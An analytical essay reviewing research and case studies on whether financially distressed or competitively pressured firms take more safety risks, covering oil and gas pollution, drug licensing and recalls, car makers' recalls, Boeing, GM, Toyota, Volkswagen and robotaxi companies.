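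Both practices are often legal, but they can lead to lawsuits, fines and new taxes. Flaring saves money immediately, because selling the gas would require a pipeline connection and expensive equipment. Bellon and Boualam found that pollution was 4.1% lower when a company's Altman Z-score, a standard measure of how far it is from bankruptcy, was one standard deviation higher. Pollution peaked just before companies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets them keep operating while they renegotiate their debts. A year after filing, they were 30% less likely to pollute.

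A company that filed for bankruptcy also had fewer debts to service, so it could have polluted less simply because it had more cash. A comparison of states favours the gambling explanation, because distress raised pollution only where businesses considered the courts harsh or unpredictable. Expensive lawsuits should deter a healthy company more than one close to bankruptcy, so the pollution gap between them should be wider in those states. If a shortage of cash were the only problem, companies should have protected themselves most where lawsuits cost most. The test is reasonable, but states with different courts may also differ in how easily a company can connect a well to a pipeline.

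Distressed companies also drilled about 10% to 40% fewer wells a year, so their total pollution may have fallen even though each well was more likely to pollute.

Bellon and Boualam point out that American law protects banks from their borrowers' environmental liabilities, so lenders that could stop a company from drilling in unproven places had little reason to stop the flaring. Bellon (2026) tested this in *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, using a 1996 law that reduced lenders' exposure to the cost of cleaning up polluted property pledged as loan security. Borrowers whose lenders became less exposed polluted more and cut their investment in pollution control by 14.7%, while their production and employment changed little. Lenders that faced more liability charged more for loans and may have used shorter repayment periods to monitor borrowers more closely. Of the evidence here, this comes closest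 to showing that lenders restrain only the risks they would have to pay for.

Another reason weak companies cause more harm is that stronger ones sell them their most troublesome assets. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-revenue oil and gas wells were especially likely to be transferred, and to end up with low-revenue companies. Transferred wells were five percentage points less likely to have been plugged, according to the University of Michigan's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks*. An unplugged well can contaminate groundwater or explode, and plugging a typical one costs between $22,000 and $180,000. Some of the danger at weak companies may therefore have started at strong ones, which sold the wells before they had to pay to plug them.

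### Are weak firms safer for creditors and riskier for others?

If firms endangered people mainly because others would bear the harm, finances should affect harm most where the victims are strangers. The table compares how much harm changed when a firm's finances were one standard deviation stronger.

| Study | People at risk | Measure of finances | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | Passengers and crew | Higher operating margin | 7.4% fewer accidents |
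| Cohn and Wardlaw | Employees | Lower debt | 5.6% fewer injuries |
| Bellon and Boualam | Neighbours and the public | Higher Z-score | 4.1% less pollution |
| Cohn and Deryugina | Neighbours | Higher cash flow | 2.6% to 3.3% fewer spills the next year |

The measures differ too much for the ranking to mean much, but firms were clearly not careless only about strangers' safety. One reason may be that customers punish firms less than one would expect. Stamolampros cites an estimate that a crash costs an airline's shareholders only about 1% of their shares' value. The simpler reason is that a firm desperate for cash cuts any spending it can postpone, whoever might be hurt. The oil and gas evidence is the main sign that owners also gamble with outsiders' safety.

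The claim that weak firms become safer for creditors has less support. It rests mostly on Gilje's oil companies. In the hurricane study by Aretz and colleagues, moderately distressed firms took more financial risk. Gilje's data end in 2010 and Bellon and Boualam's begin in 2012, so neither study shows the same company taking less financial risk in its drilling while polluting more. Skimping on safety can also hurt creditors eventually, because injuries and spills leave a company with less money to repay its debts. The claim is most plausible where lenders monitor a company closely but bear little of the cost of its accidents.

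Data on safety spending would settle some of these questions, but companies generally do not track it, according to Cohn and Wardlaw. Researchers therefore have to infer spending cuts from accidents.

These studies also lack evidence on competitive position, because they measure profit, debt and cash. Researchers would need to find companies that fell behind for an outside reason, such as a competitor's breakthrough, but stayed financially sound, and then count their accidents over the next few years. If accidents did not increase, the danger would come from being short of money, and a trailing firm with rich owners would be no more dangerous than the leader.

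## Drug makers: rushed deals after failed trials, and recalls under price competition

When a large drug company's most promising product fails, the company can immediately fall years behind its rivals but still have plenty of cash. Generic drug makers instead face price competition that puts pressure on every seller at once. Comparing the two helps to show whether a firm's own setback or market-wide competition leads to more risk.

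### Buying a replacement after a failed trial

Before a company can ask a regulator to approve a new drug, it normally has to test the drug on people in three phases. Phase 1 checks safety, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tries to confirm this in many more patients. According to Hermosilla's *The Impact of Accelerated Drug Development* (2020), about 40% of phase 3 trials fail. The company's own laboratories may then need years to produce a replacement.

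The quicker option is to license a drug, which means buying the right to develop and sell something that another company, often a small start-up, invented. In December 2006 Pfizer stopped its phase 3 trials of torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug. Within five months it had licensed apixaban, which prevents blood clots. The speed puzzled Manuel Hermosilla, a marketing researcher at Johns Hopkins University, because such deals usually take most of a year, as Pillar (2020) reports in *The Compounded Risk Of Early-Stage Biopharma Licensing Deals*. A buyer may look at candidates from 80 to 100 firms to find one or two worth pursuing, and then has to check the science and the patents and negotiate a contract. (Apixaban later reached the market as Eliquis, so the deal that prompted the research turned out well.)

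Hermosilla (2019), in *Rushed Innovation*, examined licensing by 20 of the world's largest drug companies between 2001 and 2015, treating each company's work in one field of medicine, such as cancer, as a separate unit. The sample included about 400 phase 3 failures. A weak drug will probably fail eventually, but when it fails depends on things like how fast the trial recruits patients, so the timing is close to random.

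In *Reactive Outsourcing of Technological Innovations*, an earlier draft of the study, Hermosilla (2018) found that 32% of units licensed a drug in the year after a failure, compared with 19% of units without one. This gap exaggerates the effect of a failure, because units with many drugs in development have more failures and also buy more drugs. Hermosilla therefore estimated each unit's chance of a failure from the number of drugs it had in phase 3 and how long they had been there, and compared units with similar chances.

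In Hermosilla's published study, phase 3 failures raised licensing by 23% within a year. Pillar reports that drugs licensed during that year were 16% more likely to fail than those licensed in normal times. The statistical evidence is not strong. In one of the simpler estimates in the appendix, a failure raised the chance of licensing by 3.3 percentage points and lowered a licensed drug's chance of passing each stage of development by 3.6 points. If failures had no effect, chance would still produce estimates that far from zero between 5% and 10% of the time. Most of the estimates grew when Hermosilla left out complicated cases, such as a compound that failed in two diseases at once, which makes a fluke less likely.

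The 2018 draft gave larger effects. Licensing rose by 32% on average, and by 47% in the half of cases where the response was statistically clear. Drugs licensed after a failure were 15% to 28% less likely to pass a stage, depending on the method. In a trade magazine article, *Negative Shocks May Hit Twice in Pharmaceutical Development*, Hermosilla (2020) wrote that licensing "about doubles" after a failure, which is more than even the draft's unadjusted comparison shows, and that the rushed drugs were about 10% less likely to reach the market. The direction of the effect is the same in every version, but its size is uncertain.

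### Why the rushed drugs did worse

Unfamiliar science does not explain the difference. In the draft's data, buyers had already worked with the technologies behind 60% of the drugs they licensed after a failure and 61% of the others.

The contracts are a more likely explanation. Development sometimes stops because the two companies end their agreement, rather than because either gives up on the drug. Among terminated drugs, this was the reason for 12% of those licensed after a failure and 6% of the rest. Hermosilla takes this as a sign that hurried negotiators left out rules the partners later needed, such as when the start-up's scientists could publish their results. But broken agreements were only a small share of all terminations, so they cannot be the whole explanation.

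In the published appendix, Hermosilla found no sign that projects for drugs bought in rushed deals ended any sooner than others. This suggests that companies weren't buying the drugs to shelve them before a competitor could develop them, since they would then have shut the projects down quickly to avoid paying for more trials.

It is also unclear what the companies gained by hurrying, since their share prices did not rise when they licensed a drug, whether or not a failure had come first. Hermosilla told Pillar that because drug research so rarely succeeds, companies reward research managers for activity, such as the number of deals they strike and the size of their pipeline (the set of drugs in development). Most of the payment for a licence also depends on later results, so a drug that fails early costs the company relatively little. A manager whose main project has just failed can therefore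 license a drug to restore the pipeline, and perhaps a bonus.

This behaviour resembles the search for a quick fix that Cyert and March described, especially if, as Hermosilla suspects, companies usually returned to old leads after a failure rather than starting a new search.

The 2018 draft found that larger firms, with active pipelines and strong market positions to defend, were the most likely to react to a failure. That would count against the idea that firms that are behind take the most risk, but the published appendix shows a different pattern. Units with a larger share of the approved drugs in their field reacted less, and units with a poor recent record in development reacted more, although units with strong pipelines still reacted more than others. These are correlations between uncertain estimates, and a change of method reversed one of them. The sample also contained only very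 large companies, so even the weakest was hardly a typical follower.

### When a drug already on sale gets a warning

A company can also suffer a setback after its drug has reached patients. The FDA used to issue Public Health Advisories when it learned of a serious new risk from an approved medicine. Krieger, Li and Thakor (2021), in *Find and Replace*, studied 607 listed drug companies from 2000 to 2016, of which 54 received at least one of 175 advisories. Companies can hardly plan for these warnings, since only 11 of the 7,446 safety reviews the FDA supported in 2017 ended in one.

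The researchers compared companies in the year of an advisory and the three years after with companies that had not recently received one, allowing for lasting differences between companies. After an advisory, a company's chance of buying a drug project in a given year rose by 8.3 percentage points. The average company in the sample made such a purchase in 6% of years. The purchases were mostly of drugs in phase 2 or later, and in the same field of medicine as the drug with the warning. The companies did not start more projects of their own.

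Krieger and colleagues attribute this to the sales staff, factories and contacts with doctors that the damaged drug leaves idle. A company that has spent years getting to know diabetes specialists cannot use those contacts to sell an arthritis drug, so it wants another diabetes drug soon. Payments to doctors show part of this process. After an advisory, companies paid each doctor who had promoted the drug $846 a month less for doing so and $290 a month more to promote their other products.

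Only companies with few drugs in phase 3 increased their buying and research spending. Those with several late-stage drugs could wait for one of them to succeed. The study separates companies with a replacement coming from those without one, so in this respect it gives better evidence than Hermosilla's that being behind matters.

The purchases may not have been reckless. Share prices rose around the announcements, by more than for drug purchases that followed no advisory. The contrast with Hermosilla's licences may arise because the purchases handed the whole project to the buyer, whereas a licence usually requires two companies to work together for years, which gives them more to disagree about. Hermosilla adds that takeovers of whole companies are much larger than licences and so get closer scrutiny from shareholders. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

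Krieger and colleagues found that companies that were developing drugs in the same field but had none on sale there started fewer projects and ran fewer late-stage trials in the field, presumably because the warning made it look less attractive. If rivalry were driving the response, these companies should have rushed to take the damaged drug's customers.

A setback may even make firms more careful. Akari, Chatterjee and Higgins (2024), in *Don't Throw the Baby Out With the Bathwater*, found that when firms invested in development after trouble with a product, they tended to have fewer and milder problems later. Their competitors seemed to learn from the trouble and made similar investments, which is in tension with the retreat that Krieger and colleagues observed. Money can also encourage bolder research. Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou (2021), in *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, found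 that companies developed more novel drugs after becoming richer, even though novel drugs were less likely to win approval. So companies are more willing to back an unusual idea after a windfall than after a setback, when they tend to buy something close to finished.

### What a compulsory test changes

Both kinds of purchase mainly put the buyer at risk. If a company hurriedly licenses a drug that doesn't work, the drug will most likely fail in a trial, and the company will lose what it spent. Trial volunteers face some danger, but the drug never reaches a pharmacy.

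This protection depends on what share of unsafe drugs the tests catch. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 candidate drugs are unsafe, and that haste raises the number to 300. With no test before sale, haste would expose patients to 100 more unsafe drugs. If trials and regulators catch 95% of unsafe drugs, 10 get through without haste and 15 with it, so patients are exposed to only five more. The companies bear nearly all the cost of the other 95, in wasted trials.

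If the companies are careful but the examiners are rushed and catch only 80% of unsafe drugs, 40 get through instead of 10. On these numbers, rushed examiners harm patients more than rushed companies do.

A compulsory test also makes rushing less profitable. Without one, a firm would gain months of income by skipping its own checks. If the firm must pass a phase 3 trial, skipping an early check saves a little time but makes an expensive failure later more likely.

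The evidence on quick approvals is consistent with this. The FDA's breakthrough therapy programme speeds up work on certain promising drugs without dropping safety checks. ITIF, a think tank that favours faster approval, summarises a study of the programme in *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025). The study found that the programme cut late-stage development time by 23%, and that its drugs were as safe after approval as similar drugs that took the ordinary route.

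Researchers at Harvard Business School, the University of Texas at Dallas and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. According to Pharmaceutical Technology, they found that "December drugs", which regulators approved in an end-of-year rush, were associated with significantly more adverse events, ranging from hospital stays to deaths. The drugs with the hastiest reviews had the most adverse events.

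An adverse event is harm reported after a patient takes a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. A drug for very sick people might be reviewed quickly and also have more deaths among its users, so the comparison has to account for the type of drug. If the finding holds, it concerns pressure on the regulator rather than the company, though a company under pressure has reason to welcome a quick review.

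### Cheap copies in crowded markets

A generic drug is a copy of a brand-name drug, usually sold at a much lower price. Its maker does not have to repeat the clinical trials, but must show that the copy acts in the body as the original does. It must also satisfy the FDA that its factory can make the drug consistently from batch to batch (Wosinska 2025).

But a factory that passes this test may then make the drug for decades. In *Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry may put patients at serious health risk*, Roddel (2018) notes that federal manufacturing rules require a company to train its employees but let it decide how and how thoroughly. Rachna Shah, who studies the industry's recalls, told Medical Xpress (2018) that makers can also save money by hiring less experienced workers, servicing machines less often or buying cheaper ingredients. A test before sale is much better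 at catching a bad formula than at catching maintenance neglected five years later.

Competition from generics puts drug makers under severe pressure to cut costs. ASPE's *Analysis of New Generic Markets* (2025), from the research office of the US health department, found that prices fall by about 20% when a drug has about three generic competitors and by 70% to 80% when it has ten or more.

In *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry*, Ball, Shah and Wowak (2018) examined 939 recalls by 64 drug companies between 2002 and 2014. They measured competition with the FDA's Orange Book, a yearly list of approved drugs that distinguishes originals from copies. When competition was higher, serious recalls (Classes I and II) were more common and minor ones (Class III) were less common.

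Minor recalls may have dropped because firms had fewer minor faults or because they recalled fewer of the faulty products. Managers have little choice about recalling a contaminated heart drug, because patients may die and the FDA will find out, but a company with thin profits may let a slightly wrong label pass. Suppose a firm with few competitors has 10 serious faults and 10 minor ones a year and recalls the product every time. When competition increases, it cuts corners and has 14 of each, but it recalls the product for only half of the minor ones. It would then have 14 serious recalls and 7 minor ones, even though both kinds of fault had become more common.

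Alternatively, crowded markets may really have fewer minor faults. A pharmacist can see a crooked label but not the inside of the factory, so a maker competing for orders might take more care over packaging while spending less on maintenance. The recall records would look the same under either explanation.

The first explanation seems more likely, because badly trained staff should make small mistakes as well as large ones. Ball and colleagues also lean towards it, and suggest that the FDA look more closely at customers' complaints about firms that face heavy competition. Complaints would also help settle the question, because managers can decide against a recall but can't stop pharmacists from complaining to the FDA. If complaints about labels rise with competition while Class III recalls fall, companies are keeping quiet about labeling defects.

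The study shows only that competition and recalls are correlated. Drugs with ten competitors may differ from drugs with two in other ways, such as how hard they are to make. Falling prices also leave companies short of money, and Kini and colleagues found more recalls among indebted companies, so competition may increase recalls partly by weakening firms' finances.

The study also does not show which sellers in a crowded market cut the most. Ball (2025) told the US Senate that tracing poor quality to a country, firm or plant requires knowing where the drug was made, and that this has been a main obstacle to research on generics. There is some reason to expect quality problems among leaders and followers alike. Brookings' *When cheap becomes fragile* (2026) describes a market in which a few powerful buyers and intense price competition squeeze out spending on manufacturing quality. Buyers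 can compare prices much more easily than factories, so a careful maker risks losing orders to a careless one, and being ahead gives it little protection. Credit rating agencies, which compete for business from the issuers whose debt they rate, may face a similar problem.

In this industry, then, competition across the market is more clearly linked to danger for patients than a company's own setbacks are. But the comparison is uneven because the studies measured different outcomes. Hermosilla counted drugs that failed before they went on sale, Krieger and colleagues counted purchases, and Ball and colleagues counted faults in drugs that people were already taking. A fairer test would track whether recalls increased at a company's factories in the few years after a phase 3 failure. A failed trial could lead a company to cut its maintenance budget as well as to sign a hasty licence, and these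 studies would not have detected the cuts.

### Slow recalls and quarterly earnings

Managers can also endanger patients by delaying recalls. *Short-termism, Bad News Disclosure, and Public Health* (Kim, 2023) studied whether drug companies under pressure to produce good short-term results took longer to recall products after reports of adverse events reached the FDA's public database between 2012 and 2017.

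Kim measured this pressure in three ways. The first was how often a company met or beat stock analysts' forecasts of its earnings per share by two cents or less, which suggests that its managers were straining to reach them. The second was how widely its shares were spread among investors. The third was whether it bought back shares when it would otherwise have narrowly missed its earnings target, since having fewer shares raises earnings per share. Kim classed the top quarter of companies on each measure as under pressure.

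These companies were 48% to 77.5% less likely than others to recall the same drug at any given time. If an ordinary company had a 10% chance of recalling a drug in a given month, a company under pressure would have about a 2% to 5% chance. Because the comparison is between companies selling the same drug, differences in how dangerous the drugs are seem unlikely to explain the delay. Kim also adjusted for the number and severity of adverse events.

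Drugs from the companies under pressure had 10% to 48% more adverse event reports. Kim attributes this to more patients being harmed while the companies waited. The companies may also have made lower-quality drugs to begin with, or sold more of them, so the increase is weaker evidence than the delay itself.

Kim's first measure also avoids the problem of hidden targets, because analysts publish their forecasts before the results come out. A company that leads its market can still be a cent short of the forecast, and a recall would then be as unwelcome to it as to a struggling rival.

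In the 60 days after a recall, shares of the fifth of companies that were slowest to recall products did about 13 percentage points worse than those of the quickest fifth. Managers who delayed in the hope of protecting the quarter's earnings may have cost shareholders more later. But companies may wait longest when their news is worst, in which case their shares would have fallen further even after a prompt recall.

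## Car and aircraft makers: catching a rival or chasing first place

A company chasing first place may push its engineers and factories as hard as one trying to catch up. Car and aircraft makers are a useful test case because car owners have rated their cars' reliability for decades and investigators have traced several of the worst failures to particular decisions.

### Car makers in the middle

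Rhee (2009), in *Does Reputation Contribute to Reducing Organizational Errors?*, compared car makers that sold in the United States between 1975 and 1999. Rhee ranked them each year by reputation for quality, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, using the reliability problems that owners had reported to Consumer Reports over the previous five years. Rhee then counted each maker's recalls in the following year, both in total and for severe recalls alone, which involved a significant hazard and made up just over half of the total.

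Rhee had reasons to expect either result. A maker with a poor reputation may search harder for faults because it can see that it is far behind its rivals. A maker with a good reputation has more to protect, but it may also grow complacent and blame its defects on bad luck.

A curve fitted the data on reputation and severe recalls much better than a straight line, which was almost flat. Rhee's estimates imply that a maker with reputation score R has severe recalls at e^(2.093R − 2.205R²) times the rate of an otherwise similar maker with the worst reputation.

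| Reputation for quality | Score | Severe recalls relative to the worst-rated maker |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 1.00 |
| One standard deviation below average | 0.22 | 1.42 |
| Average | 0.49 | 1.64 |
| One standard deviation above average | 0.76 | 1.37 |
| Best | 1 | 0.89 |

The makers in the middle did worst. Rhee suggests that managers of a badly rated maker see a large gap between it and its rivals, while managers of a well-rated maker fear losing what they have. Managers in the middle have neither worry, so they give potential defects less attention. Two industry experts Rhee interviewed gave a similar account, but nobody measured managers' attention.

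Madsen's study of airlines also found the most accidents in the middle, among airlines close to their profit targets. Both studies count against the idea that danger keeps rising as a firm falls further behind.

Differences in reporting could also produce the curve. Suppose the worst-rated maker has 10 dangerous defects a year and recalls cars for 40% of them, a middling maker has 8 and recalls for 75%, and the best has 4 and recalls for all of them. They would have 4, 6 and 4 recalls, so the middling maker would look the most dangerous even though defects fell as reputation improved. Recall counts also matched reputation poorly at the extremes. In 1999 Lexus, which had the best reputation, and Hyundai, which had the worst, announced the same number of recalls.

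Rhee found no link between recalls and competition in the car market. In the generic drug industry, by contrast, serious recalls were more common in crowded markets. One plausible reason is that car buyers, unlike buyers of generic drugs, can look up reliability ratings, so a careful maker can charge more. But Rhee's test was weak because it used one competition score a year for the whole market, which gives only 25 values, and competition increased over the period while much else in the industry also changed.

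### What a good name is worth

Rhee and Haunschild (2006), in *The Liability of Good Reputation*, studied the same market over the same years and found that highly reputed makers suffered a larger market penalty for recalls, presumably because buyers had expected better of them. The penalty was smaller for makers with few equally reputed substitutes and for specialists, whose customers cannot switch as easily. According to Rhee's later paper, only severe recalls damaged sales.

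This penalty gives a well-regarded maker a reason to prevent defects, but also a reason to keep quiet about any that occur. Jovanovic's *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* uses recalls and share prices to estimate that reputation accounts for 8.3% of a firm's value. For a company worth $100 billion, that would be $8.3 billion, enough to make managers hesitate before announcing a fault nobody else has noticed.

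A trailing maker with a poor reputation has less to lose. If only the penalty kept makers careful, the worst-rated makers would have had the most severe recalls, unless they were hiding many of them.

### Factories that run too full

Some defects come from selling too many cars rather than too few. In *Plant Operations and Product Recalls in the Automotive Industry*, Shah, Ball and Netessine linked seven years of production data from North American assembly lines to recalls. Building a car model in a plant that ran above 100% of its normal capacity, by adding overtime or extra shifts, was associated with more than eight additional recalls, at a cost of about $167 million.

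In INSEAD Knowledge's *Avoiding the Damage of Product Recalls*, Netessine says that busy plants also had more recalls for design faults, although the plants don't design the cars. This is probably because workers on a crowded line have less time to notice that something doesn't fit. In a 1993 case study of a factory that Toyota and General Motors ran together, workers often forced badly designed connections into place to keep up with the line.

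Product variety mattered too. Four more factory-fitted options were associated with two more recalls, which cost $46.2 million. Building several models in one plant made a difference only when the plant was also very busy. Both leading and trailing makers add options to attract buyers. New technology may not be to blame, since *Does New Technology Impact Product Recalls?*, an undergraduate thesis by Slaats (2017), found no link between recalls and options such as navigation systems or stability control.

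A plant usually runs above capacity because customers want more cars than the maker planned to build, which happens more often to growing firms than to those losing customers. This evidence therefore supports the view that ambition can be as dangerous as decline. But a struggling maker that closes some factories to save money can also overload the rest. A popular model also has more owners to discover its faults, so some of the extra recalls may reflect better detection rather than worse assembly.

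### Waiting for another maker to go first

Car makers also seem to time their recalls by watching one another. *Hiding in the Herd* analysed 3,117 car recalls over 48 years and found that 73% of them came in clusters. A cluster typically began after 16 days without a recall and lasted 34 days, with between seven and eight recalls after the first. The stock market penalty was up to 67% larger for the first recall than for those that followed.

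A carmaker that knows about a defect can reduce the damage to its share price by waiting for a competitor to announce one first. In August 2017, Ford recalled cars with leaky fuel tank valves, and within days Honda announced a fuel tank recall and Chrysler an oil hose recall (Roddel 2021, *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties*).

The lower penalty gives makers a motive to wait but does not prove that they did. A recall might also prompt other makers to check the same part on their own cars, which would produce clusters of recalls and make drivers safer. Regulators could distinguish between these explanations if they knew when each maker learned of its defect. The FDA requires drug and device makers to report that date, but NHTSA does not require it of car makers.

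A delay of a few weeks would barely change the yearly totals that Rhee used, but the worst delays have lasted years.

### Boeing and General Motors: losing ground

Boeing developed the 737 MAX because a rival had overtaken one of its products. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. The following month the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft business told employees that it would probably design a new small aircraft rather than put new engines on the 737. That spring, the chief executive of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, reportedly warned Boeing that the airline was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. By August, Boeing had decided to update the 737 instead, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification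 of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). An update would be quicker, and an industry analyst estimated that it would cost about $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for a new aircraft.

The larger engines had to sit further forward and higher on the wings, which made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions. Boeing added software, MCAS, to push the nose back down. It allowed MCAS to act on a single sensor, did not classify it as critical to safety, and did not tell most pilots that it existed. Boeing also wanted pilots to be able to switch to the new model without simulator training. Its engineers had raised concerns about the single sensor and about MCAS activating repeatedly. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

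The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, put much of the blame on pressure to compete with Airbus. The documents support them on the choice of aircraft and the tight schedule. But a shortage of cash would be a poor explanation for skimping, because Boeing spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks and $17.4 billion on dividends between 2013 and 2019, together about six times the estimated cost of developing a new aircraft. According to the review by Astvansh and colleagues, some researchers have studied buybacks as a cause of recalls in their own right.

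Rivalry with the A320neo does not fully explain the 737 MAX's problems either. Regulators grounded Boeing's 787 Dreamliner in January 2013 after two battery incidents. According to the committee's report, accident investigators had already found flawed safety assumptions and weak FAA oversight in that programme. The 787 was a new design that Boeing had begun years before Airbus launched the A320neo. If Boeing made similar mistakes on both aircraft, part of the problem was how the company worked, whether or not it was behind a rival.

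General Motors (GM) was still the world's largest car maker in 2002, but it was losing market share at home and would go bankrupt in 2009. In 2002, one of its engineers approved an ignition switch that fell far below the company's specification. The switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine, the power steering and the power brakes. A Cobalt stalled on a GM test track in 2004 when the driver's knee brushed the key, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). GM's engineers did not realise that the fault also disabled the airbags, so they treated it as an inconvenience to customers.

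That mistake made the repair subject to GM's cost-cutting. Anton Valukas, the lawyer who investigated the delay for GM's board, told senators that engineers had argued over whether a repair was worth the money because they didn't understand that the fault was a safety defect (Valukas 2014, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*). In 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a better one but kept the same part number, which confused investigators for years. GM did not recall the cars until February 2014. It first linked 13 deaths to the switch, and the total later reached 124.

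Valukas's report, as quoted in Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle*, describes the 2000s at GM as a time of "extraordinary cost-cutting". GM reduced its engineering staff, and the team that collected safety data for regulators shrank from eight people to three. According to The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released*, Valukas found no explicit decision to trade safety for money but thought cost pressure may have played a part.

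GM employees consistently said that cost should not matter once they had identified a safety problem. If so, cost pressure caused harm earlier, when overstretched engineers had to decide whether a problem was about safety. But a shortage of money cannot explain the whole delay. By 2011 GM was making large profits again, and its staff knew that airbags were failing to open and that the switch might be the cause, yet they took about three years to recall the cars.

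### Toyota and Volkswagen: aiming for first place

In 2002 Toyota set a goal of winning 15% of the world car market, and in 2008 it overtook GM as the world's largest car maker. In 2009 and 2010 it recalled about 9 million vehicles, many of which had accelerator pedals that could stick or get trapped by a floor mat. Researchers have associated the problem with 37 deaths, according to Roddel. Toyota's president, Akio Toyoda, told Congress in 2010 that the company might have grown too quickly and had lost sight of its usual priorities, which put safety first and sales volume last.

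Toyoda's account fits the evidence on overloaded factories, although growing too fast is also a more flattering fault to admit than carelessness. It does not explain why Toyota misled the public about the defects, as the company admitted doing when it paid $1.2 billion in a 2014 settlement with the US Justice Department. Protecting its reputation, which was among the best of any car maker, is a more direct motive for misleading the public.

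Volkswagen was climbing worldwide but trailing in the United States, where it had only about 2% of the market. Under a plan made public in 2007 and 2008, it aimed to become the world's leading car maker by 2018, partly by selling far more cars in the American market. Its diesel cars were central to that effort. But its engineers could not make the engine meet American limits on nitrogen oxides and still satisfy buyers, so they installed software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software when American regulators exposed the cheating in 2015.

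Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests began in 2006, before the company announced its plan to become number one, according to the facts it accepted when it pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017. The plan therefore did not start the fraud, though it may have made it harder to abandon. The original pressure came from a promise to sell a clean, cheap diesel in a market where Volkswagen was weak.

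The four companies are hard to sort into firms falling behind and firms chasing first place. GM was the largest but in decline, Boeing was rich but had fallen behind with one aircraft, and Volkswagen was behind in some markets and ambitious in others. Only Toyota is a clear case of a firm hurt by its own success. Four famous scandals also can't show how often such firms fail.

The Boeing and Volkswagen cases show how the pressure reached engineers. Managers committed to a product's cost and launch date before they knew whether engineers could make it safely or legally. A company can make such a commitment to catch a rival or to overtake one. The comparison with Airbus suggests that the commitment alone did not cause Boeing's failure, since Airbus also put new engines on an old design. But Airbus had chosen its own timetable, while Boeing was responding to Airbus's.

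### Robotaxis: Waymo and the companies behind it

Driverless taxis allow a closer comparison because several companies have been trying to provide the same service, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has led for most of that time.

Uber was well behind its competitors in self-driving in March 2018, when one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking for whenever its own software was driving, and the safety driver was watching a video on a phone. Some months earlier, Uber had reduced the staff in each test car from two to one.

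The New York Times reported soon afterwards that Uber's cars were struggling to average 13 miles without a human taking over, while Waymo's cars in California averaged about 5,600. The companies drove on different roads and counted takeovers differently, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Uber's staff were also preparing to demonstrate the cars to their new chief executive. Uber is one of the clearest cases of a trailing firm removing a safeguard, although wanting to save money or collect test miles faster would have led to the same decision.

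Cruise, GM's robotaxi company, had less experience than Waymo but was expanding into new cities faster. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude towards regulators.

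The collision began with someone else's mistake, so it is weak evidence that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than Waymo's. The false report is stronger evidence of how a company behaves when bad news threatens its expansion. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

Other followers gave up without a notorious crash. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, their joint self-driving company, in 2022, when Ford decided that profitable driverless cars were still far off. Uber also quit, selling its self-driving division in 2020. Liu's model of a race predicts that followers will quit once they are too far behind. Counting only Uber's crash and Cruise's collision would make followers look more dangerous than they are.

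Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, years after Waymo started a driverless service. At first a Tesla employee sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car. Tesla reported several crashes to NHTSA in the first few months but withheld its written descriptions of them as confidential business information, so outsiders could not tell whether the software or another driver was at fault.

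NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated cars but not how many miles those cars drive, so its data show the number of Tesla's crashes but not the crash rate. Robotaxi crashes also need to be counted separately from the much larger number of crashes in customers' own Teslas, where a human driver is responsible even when the car is steering.

Waymo has a far longer record than Tesla. By its own analysis, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, Fortune, November 2026). This doesn't show how Waymo compares with Tesla.

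Waymo has made mistakes despite being ahead. In December 2025 it recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a section closed for construction and one had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it stopped driverless freeway trips across the country for the second time that year, according to Fortune. By the end of the month it had announced two more safety recalls, one of which did not yet have a repair (Carscoops, November 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

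These lapses could mean that Waymo expanded too quickly, as Toyota did. They could also result from scale alone. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, so its cars meet unusual roadworks or police roadblocks long before a smaller company's cars do. The same weakness might go unnoticed for years at a smaller rival.

Small fleets also produce unreliable crash rates. Suppose a leader has 0.8 injury crashes per million miles and a follower's cars are exactly as safe. In its first million miles, the follower has a 45% chance of no injury crashes, which would make it look perfectly safe, and a 19% chance of two or more, which would make it look at least two and a half times as dangerous as the leader.

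A company can also change its crash rate by changing where it drives, because cars usually crash less often per mile on freeways than on city streets, though at higher speeds. Human supervision can make a car look safer than its software is, because an attentive employee prevents crashes that the software would have caused, while an inattentive one, like Uber's, prevents very few.

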